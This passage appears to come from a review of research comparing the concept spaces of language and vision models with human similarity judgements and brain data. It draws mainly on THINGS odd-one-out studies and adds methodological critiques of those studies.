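Xu and colleagues used definitions instead of names and had the model find the word for each one. Their prompt contained several descriptions from THINGS, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. If the new description is "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model should continue with "moon". As the concept's vector, they took the second-to-last layer's activations at the last arrow, where the model has processed the whole definition but has not yet produced the name.

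LLaMA3-70B produced the right name 79.5 per cent of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5 per cent of the time with 24. It still got 77.5 per cent right when the researchers shuffled all the words of each definition. The words of a definition are therefore often enough to identify an object, whatever their order, so the high naming score is only limited evidence that the model combines them as a reader would.

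In another test, they put the description in the prompt with a false label, such as a random letter. With no other examples, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the correct word more often. The smaller LLaMA3-8B improved less, particularly when the label was a meaningless string.

The number of examples in the prompt also affects the concept space. The similarity matrix from prompts with one example correlated at 0.80 with the matrix from prompts with 120 examples. With 24 examples the correlation was 0.97, so the space is fairly stable from there on.

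The researchers then used the vectors to predict people's odd-one-out choices on more than 450,000 THINGS triplets. The last column of this table gives the share of the distance from guessing to the noise ceiling:

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 0% |
| FastText | 43.5% | 30% |
| DeConf sense vectors | 49.7% | 48% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 52.4% | 56% |
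| Noise ceiling | 67.7% | 100% |

LLaMA3-70B did well considering that it was given definitions while people saw photographs, and that its vectors weren't fitted to human choices. But it failed to predict almost half of what a model could, and its lead over the sense vectors is small for a model with 70 billion parameters.

The vectors did better at sorting objects into categories. For each of the 962 concepts that passed the category filter, the researchers computed the average vector of every category without that concept, then assigned the concept to the nearest average. This method categorized 90.6 per cent of concepts correctly, compared with 85.1 per cent for sense vectors and 77.9 per cent for FastText. Some finer patterns also matched human data, such as body parts being closer to man-made objects than other animals were.

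A model can separate categories well and still predict only half of people's choices, because most random triplets contain objects from three different categories. For those triplets, category membership alone isn't enough to predict the choice.

Xu and colleagues also repeated the semantic projection test of Grand and colleagues. They gave the model the two extremes of a category as examples (an ant and a whale for the size of animals) and asked it to rate each item. They then measured where each item's vector fell on the line between the extremes. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with the 0.47 Grand and colleagues got from GloVe.

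Leaving out the two extreme items reduced this only to 0.80. However, the vectors come from the point where the model is about to give a rating. This makes the test close to asking for the rating directly and gives the model an advantage over GloVe.

### Brain responses and missing colours

Xu and colleagues compared the vectors with brain recordings from three people who had viewed photographs of 720 THINGS concepts. They averaged the responses to each concept's pictures, used ridge regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the vectors, and tested the predictions on concepts left out of the fitting. The language model's vectors predicted activity across much of the visual system, particularly in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places.

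The researchers' variance partitioning showed that the 66 SPoSE dimensions still added information in early visual areas. FastText added little to what the language model already explained. A second method, which removes the overlap between two spaces before predicting, gave a similar pattern, so the error in their printed formula for unique variance probably didn't affect the results.

To look for the missing visual information, they first used the method of Mahner and colleagues to find the SPoSE dimension that mattered most for each human choice, then counted the language model's errors for each dimension. The seven dimensions with the highest error rates were all colours: yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-coloured and white.

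Then they used ridge regression to predict each SPoSE dimension from the language model's vectors. The regression predicted animal-related, food-related and transport-related dimensions well. It did worst on colour, followed by texture and shape. The model also made the most errors on the dimensions that the regression predicted badly, with a correlation of −0.82 between the two measures.

The regression complements the error counts because it can recover a property that has little weight in the vectors. It also did badly on colour, so the vectors probably contain little colour information that a linear map can use.

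The model may still have information about the colour of a banana. The definitions seldom mention colour, and naming an object from its definition seldom requires it. Xu and colleagues compare the gap to findings on people born blind, who learn about colour largely by inference and know different things about it than sighted people do.

### Do language models converge on one space?

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 66 other open language models and correlated the similarity matrices of every pair. Models that named over 70 per cent of the concepts correctly had similar matrices, while the matrices of those below 50 per cent differed from one another. The closer a model's matrix was to LLaMA3-70B's, the better the model did at naming concepts (a rank correlation of 0.87) and on seven tests of language understanding and reasoning (0.83).

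The paper presents this as support for the idea that models trained to predict language converge on a shared conceptual structure. It is reasonable evidence of convergence in this task, but weaker evidence that the structure makes models more capable. Larger models were generally better at naming, and LLaMA3-70B was the best, so size and training could produce both the similar matrices and the higher scores.

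How much models converge also depends on the extraction method. Schiekiera and colleagues found a correlation with other models of about 0.8 with a single prompt but 0.57 with averaged sentences. Studies that use only one method may therefore overstate or understate how much models share.

Models can also reach similar final answers in different ways. In *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), the predictions of several language models correlated well with how people complete sentences, but the models differed sharply in their internal states and in how their predictions developed from layer to layer. This doesn't contradict the results with definitions, because models can arrive at similar relations between concepts through different intermediate states. But it means that one layer of one model is a poor basis for claims about language models in general.

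### What mattered in vision models

Research on which kinds of network are most human-like began with vision. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested networks on the earlier THINGS triplets, for which the noise ceiling was 67.2 per cent. They found that the training data and the training objective (what a network learns to do) affected how well networks matched human choices, while size and architecture had little effect. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, barely correlated with odd-one-out accuracy (0.10).

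Five of their networks illustrate the main results. The "raw" column uses the network's own cosine similarities, and the last column gives the accuracy after a linear transformation fitted to human choices about other objects:

| Network | Training | ImageNet | Raw odd-one-out | After transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Labelled photographs | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| NASNet-L | Labelled photographs | 80.8% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
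| ResNet-50, SimCLR | Unlabelled photographs | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | Unlabelled photographs | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Photographs and captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |

NASNet-L is far better than AlexNet at recognising photographs but barely more human-like. SimCLR is about 5 points more human-like than SwAV, although both have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs. SimCLR is trained to bring two versions of one picture together and push different pictures apart, while SwAV does not contrast pictures directly. The same advantage for this kind of contrast appears in other networks.

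Ranking the networks by either column alone would be misleading, because the order can change with how researchers read the activations. CLIP's raw vectors do worse than those of AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, but after the transformation CLIP leads by almost 7 points. CLIP's activations therefore contain more of the information behind people's choices, but the similarities between its raw vectors give that information too little weight.

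The transformation also improved the match with two other sets of human judgements, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so it had captured something more general than the odd-one-out task. Layers near the output generally worked best in these vision networks, unlike in the language models that Tikhomirova and Wulff examined.

More data of the same kind eventually stopped helping. The image-and-caption networks were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, but after the transformation they all scored between 60 and 61.5 per cent, while VICE reached 64 per cent. Networks trained on EcoSet, a photograph collection intended to bring networks closer to human perception, were less human-like than those trained on ImageNet. All these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models that combine vision and language.

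### What mattered in language models

Studdiford and colleagues asked the same question about 77 language models, with SPoSE as the human reference. They used Procrustes analysis to measure how well the human space matched the spaces they had built from each model's similarity choices about 128 objects. They used these choices rather than activations because no general method exists for finding the part of each model that holds its knowledge of concepts.

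The study first correlated each model property with the alignment score, then put all the properties into one regression that also allowed for differences between model families. Some properties concern the parts of a layer, which are the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the MLP, which then processes each token separately.

| Property | On its own | With the others held constant |
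|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher alignment | Higher alignment, the strongest effect |
| Size of the vector for each token | Higher (0.54) | Higher |
| Width of the MLP | Higher (0.40) | Higher |
| Longest text the model accepts | Higher (0.35) | Higher |
| Number of attention heads | Higher (0.52) | Lower |
| Dimension of the attention part | Higher (0.30) | No clear effect |
| Number of parameters | Higher (0.45) | No clear effect |
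| Number of layers | Higher (0.41) | No clear effect |
| Amount of training text | Higher (0.33) | No clear effect |
| Training on images | No clear effect | Lower |
| Vocabulary size, activation function | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The paper's abstract lists the dimension of the attention heads among the strongest predictors, but the paper's regression doesn't support this. Larger models usually have wider layers and more training text, so a regression on 77 models can't reliably separate the effects of these three properties. The negative result for training on images comes from only a few models.

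The clearest finding is that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, had the strongest positive influence on alignment, both in the original study and when the researchers repeated it with 213 emotion words. However, a model without this training may fail to answer the questions properly even if its activations contain the right similarities. Alignment correlated at 0.68 with scores on a test of following instructions, which fits this concern.

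A few model families have public versions from different stages of training, which allows a closer comparison. These are the alignment scores for two of them, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Stage | OLMo 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| After training on example answers | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| After training on people's preferences between answers | 0.36 | 0.35 |
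| After training with automatically checked answers | 0.24 | 0.42 |

In all four models the researchers tested, training on people's preferences raised alignment over the previous stage, by 0.01 to 0.08. Training on example answers raised it in three of the four, and training with automatically checked answers raised it in two of the three models that had this stage.

The study also included GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI. Several open models with much lower scores on standard tests were closer to the human space than GPT-5.4 was. FastText also did surprisingly well, although it had scored far below LLaMA3-70B on the triplets of Xu and colleagues. The two studies used different objects and measures, and Studdiford and colleagues used FastText's vectors directly but reconstructed each language model's space from its answers, which adds noise.

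### "Cat", "rat" and "meow"

Linhardt and colleagues read activations and found no consistent effect of size. They used 2,539 word triplets, and for each one at least 17 people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. For each layer, the researchers counted how often the word with the higher cosine similarity to the third was the one most people had chosen. Guessing would be right half the time.

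Most models scored between 77 and 82 per cent in their best layers. One of the best was OpenELM-450M, which has only 450 million parameters. Predictions from human ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and parts of the body (the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms) reached 74 per cent.

The average person agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time, so the researchers describe the best models as reaching human level. But a model that predicted every majority choice would score 100 per cent, so 82 per cent is not a noise ceiling, and the best models still get almost a fifth of the triplets wrong. Choosing the best layer on the same triplets used to score the models also raises the scores slightly. The sampling error is about 0.8 percentage points, so picking the best of several dozen layers could add a point or two.

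The best-scoring layer varied between models. In OpenELM-1.1B, agreement with people rose almost steadily until the last third of the network, while in Gemma2-2B it peaked twice.

Instruction-tuned versions often scored higher. Qwen-2.5-7B's score, for example, rose from 66 to 79 per cent. But the researchers gave the untuned models each word on its own, while the tuned models received it formatted as a user's message. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that even a short context makes activations more informative, so some of this gain may come from the format rather than the training.

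The study's title comes from one of the errors. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", while the activations of every untuned model put "rat" closer. People also matched "dryer" with "lint", while the models matched it with "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose by association where models choose by type, but they acknowledge that a few examples can't establish this. This pattern would be the reverse of what Chlapanis and colleagues found for abstract nouns, where models relied on associations when listing properties.

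The activations also gave little indication of how much people disagreed. How clearly a model's similarities favored one answer correlated only weakly, below 0.4, with how strongly people agreed. A model can therefore often match the majority's answer without representing how divided people were.

### Information that a network may not use

These studies show that activations contain information about human concepts, which a simple distance measure or linear map can often extract. Whether the network uses this information when it generates text remains untested by these studies.

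Suppose a layer has three activations, for food, animal and red, and the next layer gives the third a weight of zero. A strawberry has the vector (2, 0, 2) and a fire engine (0, 0, 2), so their dot product is 4. Changing every "red" value to 0 would reduce the dot product to 0 without changing the network's output. A similarity measure based on these activations would therefore include a human-like dimension that doesn't affect what the network does.

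Xu and colleagues concede that language models "do not necessarily draw on these representations during typical text generation". They suggest this may be one reason models still have trouble with reasoning and with combining concepts.

Taking the vector from the point where the model is about to produce an object's name provides slightly stronger evidence than most methods, because the model must use some of the information in that vector to choose the word. But choosing "badger" doesn't require all the similarities between a badger and 1,853 other objects.

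The human-like similarities could also come partly from the weights the model stores for each output word, rather than from its processing of the definition. Just before the output, the model's activations have to match the stored weights for the next word, and words with related meanings probably have similar weights. Comparing the concept vectors with these weights would show how much the definition adds.

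Schiekiera and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational and propose a direct test in which researchers change or remove particular activations and see whether the model's choices between words shift as predicted. If removing an "animal" direction made the model stop grouping animals together, while removing a random direction of the same size did not, the "animal" direction would clearly matter for that task. Researchers would still need to repeat the test on ordinary writing.

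Reading or changing activations requires access to the model's internals, so the activation studies here all use open models, the largest being LLaMA3-70B from 2024. Outside researchers can study closed models such as GPT-5.4 only through their answers.

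## Treating the model as a participant

Psychologists infer people's concepts from their choices because they can't observe the concepts directly. Researchers can do the same with a network by collecting its odd-one-out choices and fitting an embedding to them with SPoSE or VICE, as they would for people. They then compare the dimensions of the two embeddings. Because both embeddings come from the same procedure, differences between them are less likely to result from how researchers extracted them.

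Studdiford and colleagues call this kind of comparison "species-fair", although their own was only approximately fair. They asked models which of two objects was more similar to a third, whereas the human data came from odd-one-out choices. They also fitted the two data sets with different algorithms. Their checks suggest that the two procedures produce similar structures.

Researchers can compute a network's choices from its activations or, if it is a chat model, prompt it to choose. The first method takes little compute and is the only option for a network like VGG-16 that can't answer questions. Prompted choices draw on everything the model does between reading a question and answering it, but they also depend on the wording, the order of the objects and how well the model follows instructions.

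Both methods need many judgements. For 128 objects in 30 dimensions, Studdiford and colleagues give a minimum of about 26,900, which matches 128 × 30 × log₂ 128. The same formula gives about 1.3 million for 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions.

### GPT-3.5 and Gemini on the human triplets

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two commercial models the 4.7 million triplets that people had answered. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received the name and definition of each object. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs, with instructions close to those given to people.

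The researchers fitted SPoSE to each model's answers, starting from 100 columns. When two dimensions correlated above 0.4, they kept only one, and they then kept the 66 dimensions with the largest total scores. These are the main results:

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same system's held-out choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
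| Predicted against measured similarity of 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object for 95 to 99% of performance | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

The first row shows how well the embedding fitted to Gemini's choices predicts Gemini's other choices, not people's. An accuracy of 63.4 per cent means that Gemini chose in a regular way that 66 dimensions can capture. A model that grouped objects by the length of their names could also score well.

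GPT-3.5's embedding sorted objects into categories better than Gemini's, although Gemini's shared more dimensions with people's. As with the language model that Xu and colleagues tested, sorting objects well into categories doesn't guarantee human-like choices.

### Related dimensions and missing colours

Both models had dimensions for animals, food and electronics, as people do. Some of the models' dimensions were narrower than the human ones. GPT-3.5 had one for wild animals and another for livestock, and it separated frozen treats from hot drinks. Gemini's "insect-related" dimension combined the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting".

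The clearest gap was colour. The human embedding has dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model's embedding does. In one example, people chose by redness where GPT-3.5 relied on a dimension labelled "protective". GPT-3.5's gap is unsurprising, because the definitions seldom mention colour. But Gemini received the photographs and had dimensions for properties such as "grainy" and "round". It may have recognised the objects and then compared them mostly using information from its training. Recolouring the photographs would be a simple test of this.

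Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 dimensions as shared by all three systems, using a correlation of 0.2 as the threshold. With 1,854 objects, a correlation of 0.2 is well above what chance would produce between unrelated dimensions, but it is still weak. At 0.2, one dimension accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in the other, and at 0.4 for 16 per cent. A shared category boundary alone can produce a much higher correlation, as in the earlier example of danger and fur. It would therefore be better to call the 38 dimensions "related" than "shared".

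The 42 matches for Gemini may also cover fewer than 42 human dimensions. For example, the human "fluid-related" dimension split into one for containers and one for fluids.

### The count of 66 and the noise ceilings

The models have 66 dimensions because the researchers chose to match the human number, so the equal counts are not a finding. The choice has some support, since prediction accuracy for the 48 test objects levelled off at about 60 dimensions for all three systems. Fixing the number in advance is also common. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, uses 50 dimensions for each of 162 networks. But a fixed number can hide a difference in complexity, and the number of dimensions needed per object suggests that the models' choices depended on fewer properties than people's did.

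The 66 dimensions vary in stability. Over 20 runs, 37 of GPT-3.5's dimensions recurred with an average correlation above 0.9. For Gemini, 31 recurred with an average above 0.8, but one reached only 0.22.

Du and colleagues estimated each model's noise ceiling by repeating the same prompt 14 to 25 times for each of 1,000 triplets. This ceiling therefore shows how consistently a single model answers, whereas the human noise ceiling reflects disagreement between people.

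They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.01. At that setting, identical prompts should nearly always get the same answer, so ceilings of 65.1 and 73.8 per cent are surprisingly low. Something else may have varied between the repeats, such as the order of the objects.

Du and colleagues report that the embeddings reached 87.1 per cent of the ceiling for GPT-3.5, 85.9 for Gemini and 95.4 for people. These figures include the accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. Subtracting it from both the embeddings' accuracy and the ceiling lowers the figures to about 74, 74 and 91 per cent. The embeddings therefore explain less of the models' consistent behaviour than of people's.

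Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the missing colours and the counts of matching dimensions may not hold for current models. Du and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on 2,171 triplets and still found notable differences from people.

### Brain responses predicted through CLIP

Du and colleagues also compared the three embeddings with brain activity from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which people viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner. They used data from the four people who had completed every session and tested on about 1,000 photographs that all four had seen.

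Nobody had made odd-one-out choices about these photographs, so the researchers used ridge regression to predict each photograph's 66 scores from CLIP's image and text features. They did this separately for the GPT-3.5, Gemini and human dimensions.

They then applied RSA to small regions across the brain. GPT-3.5's dimensions reached about 60 per cent of the score of the human dimensions, and Gemini's about 85 per cent. When they instead used regression to predict the response at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5's dimensions reached about 90 per cent and Gemini's nearly equalled the human dimensions. Agreement was strongest in areas that respond to bodies, faces and places.

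The regression result is weak evidence that the models resemble people. All three sets of scores are weighted sums of the same CLIP features, and a regression can change the weights. Three different sets of 66 scores could therefore predict brain activity about equally well because the CLIP features themselves predict it well.

RSA keeps the weights, so its larger differences are more informative. In the areas that respond to bodies, faces and places, the human and Gemini dimensions also did better than dimensions learned from CLIP's own similarities. The choices therefore seem to contain information that CLIP's similarities lack.

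### VGG-16 and its visual bias

Mahner and colleagues computed 20 million choices for VGG-16 from its activations for 24,102 photographs, 13 of each THINGS object. The 70 dimensions that VICE found captured 84 per cent of the variance in the network's image similarities, so little was lost in reducing 4,096 activations to 70 scores.

VGG-16's similarity matrix correlated with the human one at only 0.55. Two raters classified each human and network dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing which source it came from. They agreed 82 per cent of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Most human dimensions were semantic, while VGG-16 had many more visual and mixed ones. A separate check with a text embedding gave a similar pattern, so the raters' biases don't fully explain the result.

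VGG-16 showed this visual bias even though it was trained to name objects and the activations came from the layer just before its output. The bias was even stronger in earlier layers. Apparently a network can learn to name objects correctly while still grouping them largely by appearance. Mahner and colleagues point out that people may also rely on appearance when they first recognise an object. The human data, however, come from a task that invites comparison rather than recognition.

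### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

Many of VGG-16's dimensions looked convincing by themselves. Mahner and colleagues first fitted a regression that predicts each dimension from the network's activations, with an R² above 0.75 for every dimension. This let them score any new image, and they used it for three tests:

- They made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that raised a dimension's score.
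- They used an image generator to create pictures with the highest possible scores.
- They changed the colour, shape or background of objects and checked whether the scores changed as expected.

All three tests largely supported the labels people had given the dimensions. For instance, the pictures generated for a dimension showed the property in its label.

The problems, such as high "animal" scores for cages and mesh, appeared only when the researchers compared the model's scores with human scores. A dimension for string also included objects that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

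The generated pictures probably didn't reveal this because they show only what scores highest. A dimension can have only animals at the top and still have the wrong scores for many objects further down. Naming a dimension from its top images carries the same risk, and Du and colleagues named theirs this way.

### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, recalculated the probability of each choice, and found that VGG-16 and people often made the same choice based on different dimensions.

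In the earlier example with invented scores, the probability that the model pairs the strawberry with the loaf of bread is 0.55. It falls to 0.19 without the food dimension and rises to 0.73 without the red dimension, so food matters most for this choice. A network could make the same choice for a different reason, such as both objects having a rough surface.

Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions dominated people's choices even more than they dominated the list of human dimensions. Counting dimensions therefore understates the difference between people's behaviour and the network's.

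### When answers and activations disagree

A language model has both activations and answers, so researchers can check whether the two give the same concept space. Du and colleagues did this with two open models and 48 objects:

| Model | Answers and activations | Answers and people | Activations and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

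The values are correlations between similarity matrices. Random noise in the answers can't explain much of the disagreement, because a full set of triplets for the 48 objects had 91,568 trials, or about 240 for each pair of objects.

How the researchers read the activations probably explains more of it. Qwen2-VL's activations came from its image encoder, which processes the picture before the language part of the model does. The 0.38 therefore comes from comparing the whole model's answers with the activations of one part. For Llama 3.1, they averaged the last layer's activations over all the words of a description, and Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the last layer is rarely the best.

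Llama's answers and activations matched people about equally well but matched each other only moderately, so they seem to capture partly different aspects of the human space. A weighted sum of the two matrices would correlate with the human matrix at about 0.57, compared with 0.51 for the answers alone.

Schiekiera and colleagues compared answers and activations on a larger scale. In one task, eight models were given a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Over 313 questions, the noun appeared with every other word on a 5,000-word list. In another task, the models gave five word associations.

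Similarities based on the restricted choices matched the activations better than those based on free association. The researchers think this is because free answers include so many different words that two nouns seldom share any. The choices also helped predict the activation similarities of words left out of the fitting, even after the researchers accounted for FastText, BERT and the other seven models. Answers therefore carry some information about a particular model's internal space, though far from all of it.

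In small models, the activations can match people much better than the answers do. Linhardt and colleagues also put their word triplets to the instruction-tuned models as questions. These are the shares of triplets on which each model agreed with most people, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Model | Activations, best layer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
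| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82% | 83% |

Answers in the wrong format account for only a few points of the gap between the small models' scores from answers and from activations. The activations contained the relevant similarities, but the models couldn't use them to answer the question. A low score from prompting a small model is therefore poor evidence that its concept space differs from people's. In the larger models, the two scores were almost equal, though answers and activations could still be right about different triplets.

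### How much the prompt matters

Du and colleagues thought that different wordings would have a negligible effect on their overall conclusions. A later study by some of the same researchers makes this hard to accept. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images, on 453,642 human triplets. They asked for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning first, then trained the models on human choices and tested them again:

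| Model | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Reasoning before answering moved the largest model from 11 to 62 per cent of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling of 68.7 per cent, a much larger gain than the training added. When the models answered immediately, the largest came last, so a ranking based on that prompt alone would be misleading.

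In the earlier study, GPT-3.5 was prompted to answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation could not affect its choice. If it had reasoned first, its choices and dimensions might have been different.

Du and colleagues also suggested that prompts emphasising particular attributes could bring models closer to people. In the later study, telling the 4B model which dimension had mattered most for the human choice lowered its accuracy from 53.4 to 49.0 per cent. With the full list of 66 dimensions, its accuracy was 52.7 per cent.

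Training worked better. E and colleagues found the most important human dimension for each training triplet, had a language model write an explanation based on it, and trained the models on about 80,000 examples. In a different model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, training also raised the correlation between the model's similarities and human similarities for 48 objects from 0.73 to 0.81. But after this training, a model's agreement with people is no longer independent evidence that human-like concepts emerge by themselves.

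The order of the objects also matters. McKnight and Fyshe (2024), in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, found that GPT-3.5 strongly preferred some positions in the list, while people chose all three positions about equally often. To correct for this, McKnight and Fyshe asked about each triplet in all six orders and kept the most common answer. Du and colleagues describe no such correction, so part of what looks like noise in their GPT-3.5 data may be a preference for certain positions.

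### Mixing GPT-3.5's answers with human ones

McKnight and Fyshe wanted to know whether a language model could replace some of the people in such a study. They had GPT-3.5 answer 1.46 million triplets from the names alone, which took a week and cost 722 US dollars. They then kept different shares of the human answers to the same triplets and either dropped the rest or replaced them with GPT-3.5's.

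For each mixture, they fitted an embedding and compared it by RSA with embeddings from a separate set of 1.46 million human choices:

| Share of human choices kept | Human choices only | Rest filled in by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.44 |
| 12.5% | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.93 | |

About 180,000 human choices alone gave a much better result than the same choices plus 1.28 million from GPT-3.5. The added answers probably followed a consistent pattern of their own, which the embedding had to fit, because that many answers should have done less damage if they were only noisy.

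The size of the effect depends on the similarity measure. The table uses dot products, but with cosine similarity, adding GPT-3.5's answers did less harm. At 75 per cent, the mixed data scored slightly higher (0.77 against 0.76).

Replacing a quarter of the human answers lowered the score only from 0.93 to 0.89. This is reassuring about existing data sets, since some online workers now have chatbots answer for them.

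The study also shows that a list of matching dimensions can overstate a model's similarity to humans. More than half of GPT-3.5's 39 labelled dimensions correlated above 0.5 with a human dimension of similar meaning, yet the overall RSA score was only 0.44. This may be partly because a correlation between two dimensions ignores how large they are. GPT-3.5's largest dimension, a vague one that annotators labelled "round, outdoors", was quite different from the largest human dimension. As in the study by Du and colleagues, colour dimensions such as "red" and "colorful" were among those that GPT-3.5 captured worst.

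### One model is not a crowd

Ogg and colleagues asked for ratings instead of choices, which gives a similarity matrix without fitting an embedding. They ran most word models 24 times, each time under a different name, such as "Ms. Olson", and compared the average ratings with those of their eight human raters.

GPT-5-mini's average correlated with the human average at 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.77, compared with 0.46 for GPT-3.5. Newer models usually did better, which is another reason not to generalise from GPT-3.5. There were exceptions, such as the full-size GPT-5.2, which reached only 0.71.

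Ratings from pairs of people correlated at 0.36 to 0.65, with a median of 0.50. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, because the models were compared with the average of eight people, which is less noisy than any one person's ratings. By the standard formula, a ninth person's ratings would correlate with that average at about 0.67. The best models therefore seem to predict the group's ratings better than another person would, although eight raters are too few to be sure.

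The 24 runs of a model hardly differed from one another. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all raters give identical ratings, was about 0.95 for GPT-5-mini and 0.49 for people. Removing the names changed the agreement between GPT-5-mini's runs very little. Changing the temperature affected how much the runs varied but barely changed how well their average matched people.

Some weaker models did vary about as much as people. Gemma-7b, for example, had an intraclass correlation of 0.42, but it matched the human average less well. Variation between runs can also be random, whereas the repeated triplets of Hebart and colleagues suggest that people differ from one another in a fairly stable way. A similar test for models would be to have a model rate the words twice as "Ms. Olson" and check whether the two sets of ratings agree more closely with each other than with its ratings as "Dr.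 Kim".

This difference also affects the comparison of dimensions. The human embedding pools the choices of many people, so a dimension such as "red" could come largely from a minority who often choose by colour. GPT-3.5's 4.7 million answers all came from one model, so the same dimension would appear only if that model sometimes chose by colour. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the colour gap comes from this. One way to check would be to fit separate embeddings to groups of people who differ in how often they choose by colour.

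## Which parts of the human space networks share

In the studies so far, several correlations between human and network similarity matrices are around 0.5. A network can reach that score by partly reproducing every part of the human space, or by getting only a few coarse divisions right. To tell which, researchers have to measure how much each part of the human space contributes to the score.

### What a correlation of 0.5 can consist of

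Suppose people and a network both divide 100 objects into 50 animals and 50 vehicles. In each similarity matrix, two objects from the same group are on average two standard deviations more similar than two objects from different groups, where the standard deviation is the spread among pairs of the same kind. The two matrices have nothing else in common, so the network may put the horse closer to the snake than to the donkey.

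There are 4,950 pairs, of which 49.5 per cent are within a group and 50.5 per cent between groups. The division into groups adds a variance of 2² × 0.495 × 0.505 = 1.00 to each matrix, and the unrelated details add another 1. The correlation is the shared part divided by the total:

1.00 / (1.00 + 1) = 0.50

If the details correlate at r, the overall score is (1 + r)/2, so a score of 0.6 would mean the details correlate at only 0.2.

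The result depends on the number of groups. With 20 groups of five and the same gap, only about 4 per cent of pairs fall within a group, and the correlation drops to 0.155/1.155, or 0.13. The gap would have to be 5.1 standard deviations to bring it back to 0.5. But real categories are nested, so a network that separates living things from man-made ones has divided the items roughly in half, even if it gets the 20 smaller categories wrong.

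A simple check is to correlate the matrices separately for pairs within a category. In the example this gives 0.

### Matching categories without matching objects

Takahashi and colleagues separated the two levels with Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, which tries to pair up the objects of two spaces from the distances alone. They compared 24 trained vision networks with human choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects, and used 20 broad categories such as animal, food and tool. These are the approximate results for the best-fitting plans, with the best networks of each type in the last two columns:

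| What the network learned from | RSA | Objects matched | Categories matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with captions (CLIP) | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| Unlabelled photographs, then labels | 0.45 | 10% | over 40% |
| Labelled photographs | 0.4 | 10% | over 40% |
| Unlabelled photographs (SimCLR, SEER) | 0.4 | chance | chance (15%) |
| Photographs with parts hidden (MAE) | 0.1 | chance | chance (15%) |

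Networks trained on labels and those trained on unlabelled photographs with SimCLR or SEER score about equally on RSA, but their matching rates differ clearly. A version of CLIP had the highest matching rate of any single network, 26.2 per cent, and many of its wrong matches were close in meaning to the correct ones.

The cleanest comparison involves two SimCLR networks that matched objects only at chance level. Networks of the same design matched about 10 per cent after further training with labels on the same ImageNet photographs. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is critical for fine-grained agreement, but "linguistic" seems too strong here. A network trained on labels learns to sort photographs into classes that people chose, without receiving the names of those classes. The classes alone may be enough to teach it which differences matter to people.

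It is also unclear how much training with captions improves a network's match to the human space. The CLIP networks also differ from the others in their training images, and the three that Takahashi and colleagues single out as especially good did not have the largest training sets. Several other CLIP and label-trained networks matched objects at chance level in their best-fitting plan but matched about 10 per cent correctly in the most accurate of the 500 plans, so the search probably missed some real agreement. The best network trained without labels matched only 1.46 per cent, or about 27 objects, in its most accurate plan.

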